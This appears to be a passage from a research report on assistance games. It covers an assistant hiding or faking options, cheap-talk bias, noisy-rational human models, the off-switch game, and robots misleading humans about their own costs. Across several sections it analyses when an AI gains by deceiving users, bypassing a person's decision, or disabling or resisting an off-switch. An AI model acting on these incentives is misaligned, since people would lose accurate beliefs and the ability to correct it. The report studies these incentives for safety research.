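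Early methods for solving these games were slow because the number of options to consider grew exponentially with the number of possible rewards. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) removed that exponential factor and the need to assume that the person is perfectly rational. In the larger games that could now be solved, the person taught and the robot interpreted the person's actions as teaching. The method relies on the person knowing the reward and seeing everything the robot sees.

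### When the assistant knows something the person does not

Real assistants often see more than the people they help. A chatbot may read twenty web pages and show its user only a summary. Emmons and colleagues therefore studied partially observable assistance games, in which each party makes its own observations and the assistant's actions can change what the person sees.

Observation interference here means choosing the less informative of two actions that have the same effect on the world and the same immediate reward. One signal is less informative than another if someone could produce it from the other by deleting or scrambling parts, without knowing the true state of the world. For example, a shortened copy of a list is less informative than the full list, because anyone with the full list can make the copy but can't recover the full list from the copy alone.

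In the first example, an assistant installs software on a remote machine, and the installation works half the time. The machine's error log is off, but the assistant can turn it on. The person then decides whether to run an experiment, which earns 1 point if the installation worked and loses 2 points if it failed. Without the log, running the experiment loses half a point on average, so the person does better not to run it and gets 0. With the log, they run it only when the installation has worked, and average half a point. The assistant's best plan is to turn on the log, even though this will sometimes reveal its own failure.

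Emmons and colleagues prove that, in general, if the assistant has no private information, some optimal pair of policies involves no interference. In an optimal pair where the assistant does interfere, we can replace each interfering action with its more informative equivalent. The person sees everything the assistant sees, so they can work out what the interfering action would have shown them and act on that instead. The new pair therefore earns as much as the original without hiding anything. For the same reason, extra information never hurts a perfect decision-maker acting alone, who can always ignore it.

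The argument fails when the assistant knows something the person can't work out. Suppose a person asks their computer for a list of the available versions of CUDA, a package for running programs on graphics chips. Of the ten versions that exist, some are available, and only some of those are compatible with the person's other software. The assistant can see which ones are compatible, but the person can't. The assistant can only remove entries from the list before the person picks a version to install. Both get 1 point if that version works and 0 if it doesn't.

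The assistant's best plan is to remove every incompatible version. If one of four versions is compatible, a person who picks at random from the full list succeeds a quarter of the time, while a person with the shortened list always succeeds. Showing the whole list is the only one of the assistant's 1,024 actions that avoids interference. If the assistant always does that, it reveals nothing about compatibility, so every optimal pair of policies in this game involves interference. The person does not need to know any code or even suspect that the assistant has shortened the list.

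Hiding things has a downside when the person also has private information. Emmons and colleagues tested this in a game with five products, each of which has two random scores between 0 and 1. The person sees one score for each product, and the assistant sees the other score for some of them. The assistant hides some of the products, the person picks one of the rest, and both receive the sum of its scores. In simulations with a noisy-rational person, when the assistant saw no scores, each product it hid lowered the reward. Hiding products became more beneficial as the assistant saw more scores, up to a point.

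If the person always picks the highest score they can see and the assistant sees all five of its scores, the average result is 1.33 when the assistant hides nothing and 1.42 when it hides the worst two or three products. The average falls back to 1.33 when it hides all but one, because the assistant then makes the whole decision without using what the person knows.

### Single actions and whole policies

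Emmons and colleagues define interference at two levels, which explains how the assistant with the software list can interfere and still leave the person better informed about what to install. It interferes at the level of a single action, because removing a version from the list deletes information. At the level of the whole policy, interference depends on what someone could learn from the list if they knew how the assistant shortens it. Someone who knows that it removes exactly the incompatible versions can tell that every remaining version will work. They could not have learned this from the full list, so the assistant does not interfere at the policy level.

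An assistant can also interfere at the policy level by doing nothing. Suppose it knows a door is locked. If it tries the handle where the person can see, the door stays shut but the person learns that it is locked. If the assistant could do this without any downside and doesn't, its policy leaves the person less informed than an otherwise equivalent policy would.

Emmons and colleagues prove that in every partially observable assistance game, some optimal pair of policies avoids interference at the policy level. When the assistant and the person cooperate optimally, the assistant may need to delete information to send a message, but it never needs to leave the person less informed overall. This guarantee holds only if the person follows their policy in such a pair, and the behavior that policy requires can be implausible.

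### Distorting a choice to learn what someone wants

In another example, the person has the information and the assistant needs it. The person wants to run a job on a computer cluster and must choose between two machines. Some machines are built around graphics chips (GPUs) and others around ordinary processors (CPUs), which are made by Intel or AMD. The person cares a lot about GPU versus CPU and a little about the brand. The assistant knows neither preference. It watches the person choose, and later must choose between a GPU machine and a CPU machine for them. The person's choice is worth up to 1 point and the assistant's later choice is worth up to 10.

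Suppose both machines on offer are CPU machines. If the assistant shows them accurately, the person picks their favourite brand and earns 1. The assistant doesn't learn whether the person prefers CPUs or GPUs, so it has to guess later and earns 5 on average, for a total of 6. If the assistant instead makes one of the machines look like a GPU machine, the person's choice reveals which type they prefer, and the assistant earns the full 10 later. The person gets their favourite brand only half the time, which earns 0.5 on average, so the total is 10.5.

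The assistant here has no private information, so by the earlier theorem an equally good solution exists without interference. It is a strange one, in which the person ignores the brands and uses their choice as a code, picking the first machine if they prefer GPUs and the second if they prefer CPUs. This also earns 10.5, but only if the person and the assistant have agreed on the code beforehand. Emmons and colleagues think people are more likely to simply choose the machine they like better. Given that model of the person, the assistant's best response is to interfere, at both the action level and the policy level.

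A way to communicate can remove both incentives, but the direction matters.

| Reason to interfere | Messages from assistant to person | Messages from person to assistant |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant knows which versions are compatible | Remove it | Do not remove it |
| The assistant needs to know whether the person prefers GPUs | Do not remove it | Remove it |

If messages can pass both ways, there is always an optimal pair in which the assistant doesn't interfere at either level and the person can take what they see at face value. The person also has no reason to mislead the assistant. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, model a person who tells a robot about their preferences, such as how much butter they like in a risotto. The robot then acts, does nothing, or lets the person decide. The robot is trying to maximise the person's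 utility, so the person gains nothing by lying to it.

These results assume that messages take no effort to send and that the other party understands them. Asking about GPUs once is easy, but an assistant that asked about each of hundreds of decisions would exhaust its user. Explaining why six versions of a package are incompatible also takes longer than leaving them out. Emmons and colleagues therefore expect interference to matter in practice even for assistants that can send text messages. They also find a third incentive to interfere, which arises when people make random errors and having less information makes the choice easier.

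### What if the person does not know the policy?

Emmons and colleagues' argument against the word "deception" assumes that people know the assistant's policy and can therefore form calibrated beliefs. The argument also holds if people know only how likely the assistant is to follow each of several policies.

The software list shows how much depends on that knowledge. Suppose that each version is available half the time and, independently, compatible half the time. Version 11 is not on the list, and three people consider whether it is available:

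- The first knows that the assistant removes incompatible versions. A version is missing three times in four, and in one of those three cases it is available but incompatible. This person correctly puts the chance at 1/3.
- The second thinks there is a 50% chance that the assistant removes incompatible versions, and otherwise shows everything. Judging from this one gap, they put the chance at 1/5. They are calibrated if half of the assistants they meet do in fact shorten the list.
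- The third has never heard of such assistants and assumes that the list is complete. They put the chance at zero, although the true figure is 1/3.

The reason given for avoiding the word doesn't apply to the third person. If version 11 is available but incompatible, that person falsely believes it is unavailable. They might have installed it if they had seen it, and the assistant removed it to prevent that. This is deception as Ward and colleagues define it, even though the person benefits. The first person is not deceived, because learning that version 11 was available would not make them want to install it.

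The assistant's best policy is to remove the incompatible versions whether or not the person knows it does this, because the person will install something from the list in both cases. It therefore has no incentive to mention the removal. This is harmless while the person uses the list only to choose a version, but the game doesn't model what happens if they tell a colleague that version 11 is unavailable.

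The cluster example is harder to excuse, because the assistant shows the person a machine that does not exist. Even someone who knows the policy, and so knows that the GPU machine may be fake, chooses as if it were real. They would have chosen by brand if they had seen the truth. Under Ward's definition this is deception whether or not the person knows the policy, just as a bluff deceives an opponent who knows the odds. Because the reward is shared, the assistant expects the person to benefit from the deception, but the person might not agree to it.

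### When goals are only partly shared

All of these results assume that the person and the assistant have exactly the same reward. In practice, designers may get the reward slightly wrong, or a company may give its assistant a mild preference for the company's products. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) provides economists' standard model of communication in such cases. The model covers what is now called cheap talk, meaning messages that affect the sender's and listener's payoffs only through what the listener does.

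In the simplest version, a sender observes a number $t$, which is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The sender sends a message, and a receiver who cannot see $t$ chooses an action $y$. Their losses are

$$L_{\text{receiver}} = (y - t)^2 \qquad L_{\text{sender}} = (y - t - b)^2$$

The receiver wants the action to match $t$, while the sender wants it to exceed $t$ by a fixed amount $b$, called the bias, which both know. In an MIT OpenCourseWare lecture on the model, the sender is an adviser who always wants interest rates a little lower than the central bank does.

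Complete honesty is not stable. If the receiver believed every report, the sender would report $t + b$ instead of $t$ and get exactly the action they want. The receiver knows this and stops taking the reports literally. But a vaguer message can survive. Suppose the sender says only whether $t$ is below or above some cutoff $c$. The receiver responds with the midpoint of the range, which is $c/2$ for "low" and $(1+c)/2$ for "high". For the sender to tell the truth on both sides of the cutoff, they must be indifferent when $t$ is exactly $c$, so the action they want there has to lie halfway between the two:

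$$c + b = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{c}{2} + \frac{1+c}{2}\right), \qquad \text{which gives} \qquad c = \frac{1}{2} - 2b$$

With a bias of 0.1, the cutoff is 0.3 and the receiver chooses 0.15 or 0.65. A sender who sees 0.3 wants 0.4, which is equally far from both choices. The "high" range has to be wider than the "low" range because this makes a sender whose number is just below the cutoff less tempted to exaggerate by saying "high". With a bias of 0.25, the cutoff falls to zero, so no number counts as "low". The receiver then ignores the sender and always chooses 0.5.

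The same condition applies to finer messages, and it makes each range $4b$ longer than the one below it. Fitting $k$ ranges between 0 and 1 requires a bias less than $1/(2k(k-1))$. For three ranges, that limit is 1/12, or about 0.083, so a bias of 0.1 allows at most two.

| Bias | Most messages the receiver can rely on | Receiver's average loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No limit | 0 |
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.003 |
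| 0.05 | 3 | 0.016 |
| 0.1 | 2 | 0.031 |
| 0.25 or more | 1 (uninformative) | 0.083 |

For assistants, a free and unlimited channel removes the need for interference only if the assistant's goals match the person's. At a bias of 0.25, the receiver would learn nothing even if the sender described $t$ to a thousand decimal places. But communication gets worse gradually as the bias grows, so an assistant whose reward is only slightly wrong can still tell the person a good deal.

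The sender doesn't benefit from this distrust either. With a bias of 0.1, the sender loses 0.01 on average if the sender is completely honest and the receiver trusts them completely, and about 0.041 in the best equilibrium. The sender would be better off if they could commit to telling the truth. Unreliable messages can also help. Blume, Board and Kawamura (2007), in *Noisy talk*, show that if a random message replaces the sender's about once in 126 times, three ranges become possible at this bias, and the receiver's loss falls from 0.0308 to 0.0300. Because the lowest message may be an error, the receiver responds to it with a slightly higher action. That is closer to what the sender wants, so the sender is less tempted to exaggerate.

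Nobody is fooled in these equilibria, because the receiver knows the bias and allows for it. A planner that partly shares a person's goals is therefore vague when it expects them to be suspicious. If it instead expects them to believe whatever they hear, its best response is to deceive them by adding $b$ to every report.

### Partners who do not play their part

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* warns that an actual robot needs more than an optimal pair of policies, because it must also deal with people who have not agreed to the plan. The code for choosing between machines in the cluster is one example. In another, programs trained together on the cooperative card game Hanabi learned to use the hints "red" and "yellow" to mean that a player's newest card was playable, which no human partner would guess.

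In 2019, Carroll and colleagues used the cooking game Overcooked to measure how much such assumptions lower scores. The AI cooks trained only with AI partners played as if everyone would play the way they did. Sixty people each played five kitchen layouts with one of the AI cooks. The cook trained with a model of human play scored higher than the others in three layouts and about the same as the best of them in the other two.

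The failures came from wrong predictions. A cook that had trained with copies of itself used only one of the two pots in one kitchen. When its human partner filled the other pot, the cook stood waiting for the partner to deliver soup from the first. In a ring-shaped kitchen, cooks that predicted that everyone would walk in the same direction kept colliding with people until the people gave way. The human players learned to work around these habits, which may be why the gap was smaller than in simulations.

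Having some model of people was not always enough. The researchers also tested a cook that planned its moves by searching ahead. It did well with an exact model of its simulated partner but got stuck in loops when the model was slightly wrong.

When an assistant controls what people see, the same mistake can mislead them by accident. In the thermometer example, an assistant that assumes an optimal partner may use the reading as a code, which an ordinary person will take literally. This is not deception in Ward's sense, because the assistant does not intend to mislead, but the person is still wrong about the temperature. If the assistant modeled the person as taking readings at face value, it would predict the misunderstanding and avoid it, because it would lower their shared reward.

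Later work on assistance games has moved away from assuming an optimal partner. Laidlaw and colleagues trained an assistant to help people build houses in the block-building video game Minecraft. The person knows what the house should look like, and the assistant has to infer it from what they build. There are more than $10^{400}$ possible houses, whereas earlier studies used fewer than 20 possible goals. They first trained a model to imitate human players, then trained the assistant to act as well as possible alongside a fixed model of a human. The assistant predicts the person's next actions and searches ahead for useful moves.

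With the assistant's help, a simulated person placed or broke 158 blocks instead of 200 and completed more of the house. Real players also needed significantly fewer actions, and rated the assistant almost as helpful as an expert human. The assistant also learned from corrections. When it built the walls too high and the player broke one extra block off the top, it removed the rest itself.

The experiment is good evidence that assistance games can work at a much larger scale than before. It is weaker evidence about hiding information, because both players could see every block and only the person knew the goal. The assistant had no private information to communicate by hiding blocks, so the experiment could not test the incentive that arises in the software-list example.

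## What if the planner expects people to make random errors?

A planner that expects people to make random errors may change what they see, or take decisions away from them, even if it shares their goal and has no private information. But it does not always have more reason to hide things from people who make more errors. That depends on whether it can remove the options they might choose by mistake, or can only change how it describes them.

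### Where the formula comes from

The noisy-rational formula goes back to the psychologist R. Duncan Luce, who proposed in 1959 that the odds of choosing one option over another do not depend on what else is available. If a diner chooses soup twice as often as salad, they should still do so when fish is added to the menu. Under a rule with this property, each option has a weight, and the probability of choosing it is proportional to that weight. In the noisy-rational formula, the weight is $\exp(\beta Q)$.

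Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey later brought the idea into game theory as quantal response. Feng, Ho and Tang (2022), in *Rationality-Robust Information Design*, describe it as a person adding a random amount to the value of each option and then picking the highest total. The random amount can represent mistakes, tastes that the model leaves out, or differences between people in a population. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* mentions another justification, that finding the best option takes effort and people do not always put in enough. The formula is the same in every case, so a good fit to someone's choices does not show that they were making mistakes.

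Luce's rule has a well-known weakness that a planner could act on. Suppose two phone contracts are equally good, so a noisy-rational shopper picks each half the time. If the planner lists one of them three times under different names, the rule predicts that the shopper will pick that contract 75% of the time. A real shopper who noticed the repetition would probably still pick each contract half the time.

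### A seller and an error-prone customer

Feng and colleagues study a selfish planner that knows something its audience does not. Suppose a third of a seller's products are good. A customer gains 1 from buying a good product and loses 1 from buying a bad one, while the seller earns 1 from any sale. The seller commits in advance to a rule for recommending products, and the customer knows the rule.

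If the customer chooses perfectly, the seller should recommend every good product and half of the bad ones. A recommended product is then as likely to be good as bad, which is just enough to make the customer willing to buy. But a noisy-rational customer who is indifferent buys only half the time. To sell more, the seller has to recommend fewer bad products so that its recommendations are more reliable.

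| Customer's β | Bad products the seller recommends | Chance that a recommended product is good |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17% | 74% |
| 3 | 20% | 71% |
| 10 | 30% | 62% |
| Perfect choice | 50% | 50% |

Feng and colleagues prove that this pattern holds whenever the customer has two possible actions and the seller's payoff does not depend on which product it sells. The less rational the customer, the more the seller's best rule reveals. If the payoff does depend on the product, as when a video platform earns more from some videos than others, the best rule no longer has this simple form. Not knowing β also becomes a much bigger problem. When the payoff does not depend on the product, a rule designed for a perfectly rational customer can still earn at least half of what the best rule would, but when it does, no rule can guarantee any fixed fraction of the best rule's earnings.

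Errors had the opposite effect in the betting game. Against an opponent who folded half the time, as one with β = 0 would, the planner's best response was to bluff with every losing card. The bettor profits from the opponent's random folds, while the seller loses sales when customers randomly ignore its recommendations.

### When a summary beats the manual

A helpful planner tries to reduce people's errors. Emmons and colleagues give the example of a person who must run a computer command with one of two flags (settings). The worse flag is worth 0, and the better one is equally likely to be worth 1 or 7. The person doesn't know which flag is better. The assistant can show them the manual, which lists both values, or a summary that identifies only the better flag. Showing the summary is observation interference, because anyone could write the summary from the manual. The person and the assistant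 have the same reward, and the assistant has no private information.

Let $p(x) = 1/(1+e^{-\beta x})$ be the probability that the person picks the better of two options whose values differ by $x$. After reading the summary, they expect the better flag to be worth 4, the average of 1 and 7. The average rewards are therefore

$$\text{summary: } 4\,p(4) \qquad\qquad \text{manual: } \tfrac{1}{2}\cdot 7\,p(7) + \tfrac{1}{2}\cdot 1\,p(1)$$

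| β | Summary | Manual |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.1 | 2.39 | 2.60 |
| 0.5 | 3.52 | 3.71 |
| 1 | 3.93 | 3.86 |
| 3 | 4.00 | 3.98 |
| Perfect choice | 4 | 4 |

At β = 1, a person with the manual almost never picks the wrong flag when the better one is worth 7, but does so 27% of the time when it is worth only 1. With the summary, they err less than 2% of the time. The summary makes a trivial choice look fairly important, so the modelled person takes more care over it.

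At β = 0.1, the person makes many errors with either the manual or the summary, and it helps to make them when fewer points are at stake. With the manual, the person picks the wrong flag 33% of the time when 7 points are at stake and 48% of the time when 1 point is. With the summary, they are wrong 40% of the time in both cases. The manual is therefore better, even for this much more error-prone person.

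Emmons and colleagues show that, for a single choice among fixed options, extra information never lowers the average reward if β is close enough to zero. If β is high enough, hiding information helps when that information only concerns how much better the best option is. They also prove that, for any β above zero, the assistant's best policy in some game is to interfere, because larger rewards can offset a lower β. For example, a person with β = 0.1 choosing between flags worth 0 and either 10 or 70 behaves like a person with β = 1 in the original example.

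An assistant that doesn't know β should probably show the manual here. The summary is better only when β is above about 0.77, and its advantage is never more than 0.09 points. At lower values of β, the manual's advantage reaches 0.34 points.

### Errors that depend on how hard something is to check

Emmons and colleagues motivate the example by saying that a long manual is easier to misread than a short summary, but the formula doesn't represent how hard each document is to read. The modelled person understands both documents perfectly and makes errors only when choosing.

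Zhu, Katt and Kaski (2026), in *Propose to Learn, Learn to Propose*, model the difficulty directly. Their assistant proposes changes to something a person is working on, such as a program, and the person accepts or rejects each one. The probability of acceptance is

$$P(\text{accept}) = \frac{1}{1+\exp\big(-\kappa\,[\Delta V - \rho\, g(d)]\big)}$$

where $\Delta V$ is how much the change is worth to the person, $d$ is how far it departs from the current version, $g(d)$ is how hard a change of that size is to evaluate, and $\rho$ is how much this difficulty puts the person off. The parameter $\kappa$ plays the role of β. A complete rewrite might improve a program more than a small patch, but the person may reject it because they can't check it.

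The assistant doesn't know $\rho$, but it can learn about it from the person's answers. In one of the paper's illustrations, a change of size $d$ has value $d$ and difficulty $d^2$, with $\rho$ = 0.5 and $\kappa$ = 1. The person accepts a change of size 2 half the time. The assistant learns most about $\rho$ by proposing a change of size 3, which the person would reject about 82% of the time. An assistant that plans ahead may therefore propose something it expects the person to reject, to find out how much they can evaluate. The fake GPU machine also served to draw out information, but here the proposal is real and the person is free to accept it.

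In simulations where the difficulty of evaluation was the main obstacle, a planner that looked two proposals ahead did better than planners that ignored this difficulty or looked only one step ahead. Zhu and colleagues did not test the planner with people.

### Hiding options from someone who chooses at random

Removing options works differently from changing their descriptions, because a person can't choose a bad option that has been removed. Emmons and colleagues tested this with their five-product game, in which the person sees one of each product's two scores. They let the assistant see two of the other scores and varied β from 0.01 to 100.

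At β = 0.01, the assistant did best by hiding four of the five products, which amounts to making the choice itself. This was true even though the person saw five scores and the assistant saw only two. At higher values of β, hiding a few products could still help, but hiding too many wasted what the person knew. The exact averages at the two extremes show the change:

| Products hidden | Person chooses at random | Person picks the highest score they see |
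|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.33 |
| 1 | 1.05 | 1.35 |
| 2 | 1.08 | 1.33 |
| 3 | 1.13 | 1.29 |
| 4 | 1.21 | 1.21 |

Hiding four products earns 1.21 however reliable the person is, because they can only choose the one that is left. Showing all five earns between 1.00 and 1.33, depending on the person's reliability. The assistant therefore has the most reason to hide products when the person is very error-prone. In the manual example, the same kind of person gave the assistant a reason to show the full manual. The difference is that the assistant with the manual could not remove the wrong flag.

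### Should a robot let someone switch it off?

A planner that distrusts a person's judgement can also act without asking. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies this choice. A robot is considering an action worth $U$ to a person. Only the person knows $U$. The robot can act at once, switch itself off for a payoff of 0, or wait and let the person either allow the action or switch the robot off. The robot aims to maximize the person's payoff.

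Suppose the action is worth +1 with probability 0.9 and −1 with probability 0.1. Acting at once earns 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 on average. A perfect judge would allow the good action and stop the bad one, so waiting for one earns 0.9. If the person instead makes the wrong decision 20% of the time, waiting earns

$$0.9 \times 0.8 \times 1 \;+\; 0.1 \times 0.2 \times (-1) = 0.70$$

The robot does better by acting. The errors matter because the person has many more chances to stop a good action than a bad one.

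More generally, if the person errs with probability $e$, waiting earns $0.9 - e$, so the robot should wait only if $e$ is below 0.1, the probability that the robot would be wrong if it acted alone. If the action were good with probability 0.6, acting would earn 0.2 and waiting for the same person, who errs 20% of the time, would earn 0.4, so the robot should wait. This is a simple version of the model in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues, 2017), which allows the person any error rate and the robot any belief about $U$.

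Hadfield-Menell and colleagues model a noisy-rational person, who makes fewer errors when more is at stake. Zero on their noise parameter means perfect choice and larger values mean more errors, whereas a larger β in this report means fewer errors. A 20% error rate with payoffs of ±1 corresponds to a β of about 1.4, and the robot should wait if β is above about 2.2.

If the robot's belief about $U$ is a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, the benefit of waiting over its next best option is

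$$\Delta = \sigma^2\, \mathbb{E}[\pi'(U)] - |\mu|\,\Pr(C)$$

Here $\pi(U)$ is the probability that the person allows an action worth $U$, $\pi'$ is how quickly that probability rises with $U$, and $C$ is the event that the person reverses what the robot would have done alone. The first term is large when the robot is uncertain about $U$ and the person's decisions depend on $U$. The second is the robot's expected loss if the reversals did not depend on $U$. If something random such as lightning operated the switch, the first term would be zero, and the robot would never gain by leaving it connected.

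The first term is also zero for a robot that is certain of $U$, so the robot gains nothing from waiting and loses something whenever the person might make a mistake. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of an autonomous car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. The car should drive safely to the school, and it would be irresponsible to show the toddler a big red off switch.

An overconfident robot is hard to correct. Designers could make a robot more willing to wait by programming it to be less certain than its evidence justifies. But such a robot often asks when it could safely act, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find that it is less useful, especially when it has many actions to choose from.

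A robot may also have good reason not to ask a perfect judge if it knows something the judge doesn't. In an example from *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024), an assistant has code for deleting some files. The person knows whether their computer runs an old or a new operating system, and the assistant knows which system the code was written for. All four combinations are equally likely.

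| Payoff from running the code | Old code | New code |
|---|---|---|
| Old system | 3 | −5 |
| New system | −1 | 5 |

If the assistant always asks, the person does best to allow the code only on the new system, for an average payoff of 1. The best plan is for the assistant to run old code without asking and ask only about new code. The person can then infer which code it is from whether the assistant asks, and the average payoff rises to 7/4. Garber and colleagues show with other examples that giving the person more information can make the assistant ask less often. However, more information never lowers the best achievable payoff.

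### Overriding and manipulating

A robot that acts without asking takes the decision away from the person but does not distort their judgement, so this is closer to coercion than to manipulation. In the off-switch game, the robot can't manipulate anyone because none of its actions changes what the person believes about $U$. Wängberg and colleagues nonetheless treat the robot and the person as potential opponents, because the two may disagree about what is good for the person even when the robot's only aim is to help.

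Bypassing a person and misleading them are easier to separate in the game than in practice. Suppose the designers stop the robot from acting alone but let it write the report that the person reads before deciding. With the 20%-error judge, an honest report earns 0.7. A report that always made the person say yes would earn 0.8, the same as acting alone would have earned. Blocking the override would then replace the robot's incentive to bypass the person with an incentive to mislead them. The assistant that hides four of five products is an intermediate case, since the person still clicks on a product but has no real choice.

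Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also warn that their result assumes the robot can learn about $U$ only from the person's decision. If it had another source, it might disable the switch, consult that source, and then decide for itself.

### Real errors have patterns

The main objection to the noisy-rational model is that real people make the same mistakes repeatedly. If the 20% of answers the judge gets wrong were random, with each answer independent of the last, the robot could ask five times and follow the majority. That would reduce the error rate to about 6% and raise the value of waiting from 0.70 to 0.84, which is better than acting alone. But if the judge is consistently wrong about certain kinds of action, they will give the same wrong answer all five times, and waiting still earns 0.70. A robot that assumes random errors would take this consistency as strong evidence that the judge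 was right.

The assumption also distorts what a planner learns about people's preferences. *Human irrationality* describes a simulated person who looks only a few steps ahead and goes to a nearby reward because they can't see a better one further away. A planner that assumes noisy rationality concludes that the nearby reward must be worth nearly as much as the distant one. Across the paper's simulations, this wrong assumption did much more harm than the irrationality itself.

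Fitting β to each person instead of using one value for everyone has limited benefits. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) tested this on simulated people with common biases and found that no value of β could always describe them accurately. *Boltzmann State-Dependent Rationality* (2024) lets β vary with the situation, so the model can represent someone who is reliable at easy tasks and erratic at hard ones. But the model still can't represent someone who reliably prefers the worse option.

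*The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* (Laidlaw and Dragan, 2022) applies the noise to whole policies instead of single actions. Under this model, a person who makes one kind of error is likely to make it again, so the planner can learn their habits within a short interaction. In the paper's experiments, this model predicted people's behavior better than the standard one. Laidlaw and Dragan also point out that if a model can't explain what people do when their goal is known, a planner can't reliably use it to infer their goal from what they do.

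A more accurate model of people is not necessarily safer. The patrol planner described earlier found its misleading plan only because it modelled the criminals' biases.

### When a preference looks like an error

A planner that is certain what people want has to treat every choice that conflicts with its view as a mistake. Suppose a navigation app assumes that drivers care only about time, and one driver takes the coast road on one trip in five, although it is ten minutes slower. The noisy-rational model fits this behavior with a β of about 0.14 per minute. The app's best response is to hide the coast road, because it expects this to save the driver an average of two minutes a trip. If the driver took that road for the view, the app has removed something they valued. It has also lost the evidence that could correct its assumption, because the driver can no longer choose the coast road.

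Better evidence might reveal the mistake sooner. If the driver took the coast road only on sunny days, random errors would be a poor explanation. But the app's model would have to allow for drivers valuing something besides time.

The off-switch robot faces the same problem. Before asking, it estimates a 90% chance that the action is good. If a person who errs 20% of the time says no, that chance falls only to 69%, so the robot would still prefer to act if it could. If the person errs only 5% of the time, it falls to 32%, and the robot should accept the refusal. A robot that assumes a 20% error rate when the true rate is 5% would act alone and earn 0.80, when waiting would have earned 0.85. *The Veto Variable* (2026) reports that Carey found, in work on the off-switch game, that a wrong assumption about a person's rationality or values can make a robot resist correction, even within the framework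 designed to prevent this.

People can also look irrational because they have no settled preference. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) considers someone who must choose between options they can't compare, such as two jobs that are good in different ways. They may pick one today and the other tomorrow. A robot that assumes every pair of options has a definite ranking will interpret the reversal as noise and become less willing to let them decide. The paper proposes letting people say that they can't compare the options and having the robot represent that answer.

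Uncertainty about preferences is necessary too. In their signalling version of the off-switch game, Benavoli and colleagues simulated 1,000 robots that each learned a person's preferences from 30 noisy choices. The robots never let the person decide when they used only a single best estimate of those preferences, but sometimes did when they also tracked how uncertain the estimate was.

The earlier result, that a person has no reason to mislead a robot that shares their goal, still holds in this game if the person merely can't tell similar options apart. But a person who makes random errors may do better by misreporting their preferences if they know which error they are about to make. For example, someone who would enjoy a new risotto recipe, but knows they will refuse it on impulse if asked, could exaggerate their enthusiasm so that the robot cooks it without asking. Benavoli and colleagues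 expect misreporting to stop being the best strategy when the person and robot interact repeatedly, but they leave the proof to future work.

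## What if the modelled human questions the planner's motives?

A planner gains less from misleading people if it expects them to ask why it acted. It may still gain something, because a suspicious person who can't tell an honest action from a deceptive one has to allow for both possibilities. How well suspicion protects people depends on what they believed beforehand and how far ahead they can reason.

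### Four models of someone who doesn't know the robot's goal

Losey and Sadigh compare four models of humans, including the rational and trusting humans described earlier. The other two don't learn from evidence. An informed human already knows the robot's goal, so the robot can't mislead them about it. A malleable human believes whatever the robot chooses to convey about its goal.

The rational and trusting humans both use Bayes' rule. If $b(\theta_r)$ is the probability they give to the robot having goal $\theta_r$, then after seeing an action $u_r$ they update it to

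$$b'(\theta_r) \;\propto\; b(\theta_r)\, P(u_r \mid \theta_r)$$

The rational and trusting humans' inferences differ only in the last factor. The rational human considers how likely a scheming robot with goal $\theta_r$ would be to take that action, while the trusting human considers how likely a robot with that goal would be to take it if it acted as though the human already knew the goal. The trusting human reasons correctly, but from a wrong assumption about how the robot acts.

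### Who carries the plates?

Losey and Sadigh illustrate the models with a game in which a human and a robot set a table in two rounds. Each can bring up to two plates per round, but they can't both carry in the same round. At the end, each earns 1 point for every plate on the table. For bringing $u$ plates in a round, the robot loses $\theta_r u^2$ points and the human loses $\theta_h u^2$, so they lose four times as many points for two plates as for one. The robot's $\theta_r$ is 0.2 and the human's $\theta_h$ is 0.25, but only the robot knows both values.

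Someone working alone would bring two plates per round if their cost parameter were below 1/3, one if it were between 1/3 and 1, and none if it were higher. Losey and Sadigh assume that the robot does the carrying when both parameters are known and below 1/3. It brings four plates and earns 4 − 0.2 × (4 + 4) = 2.4, while the human earns 4.

The robot can do better by bringing only one plate in the first round, which makes carrying look harder for it than it is. If the human concludes that the robot's parameter is above 1/3, they bring two plates in the second round. The robot then earns 3 − 0.2 = 2.8, and the human earns 3 − 0.25 × 4 = 2.

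| Human model | Human's prior about the robot's cost | Robot's plates | Human's plates | Robot earns | Human earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Informed | Not needed | 2, then 2 | None | 2.4 | 4 |
| Malleable | Not needed | None | 2, then 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Rational | Uniform from 0 to 1.5 | 1, then 0 | 0, then 2 | 2.8 | 2 |
| Trusting | Uniform from 0 to 1.5 | 1, then 0 | 0, then 2 | 2.8 | 2 |
| Rational | Favours low costs | 2, then 2 | None | 2.4 | 4 |
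| Trusting | Favours low costs | 1, then 0 | 0, then 2 | 2.8 | 2 |

The trick works on the trusting human under both priors. This human reasons that only a robot with a parameter between 1/3 and 1 would bring a single plate, so under the uniform prior they estimate the parameter at 2/3.

The rational human knows that some robots would bring one plate as a trick. A robot that carries everything earns $4 - 8\theta_r$, and one that succeeds with the trick earns $3 - \theta_r$, so the trick earns more whenever $\theta_r$ is above 1/7. Under the uniform prior, the rational human therefore estimates $\theta_r$ at 4/7, halfway between 1/7 and 1, and only two in nine of the robots that bring one plate are pretending. The estimate is lower than the trusting human's but still above 1/3, so the rational human carries the plates anyway.

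Under the prior that favours low costs, a robot that brings a single plate is much more likely to be a pretender. The rational human's estimate is 0.22, so the robot can't convince them and brings all the plates itself. The trusting human estimates 0.43 from the same evidence, carries two plates, and earns 2 instead of 4.

So the rational human is protected only if they already had good reason to think carrying was easy for the robot. Otherwise they are much like the opponent in the bluffing equilibrium, who knows how often the planner bluffs but can't tell which bets are bluffs.

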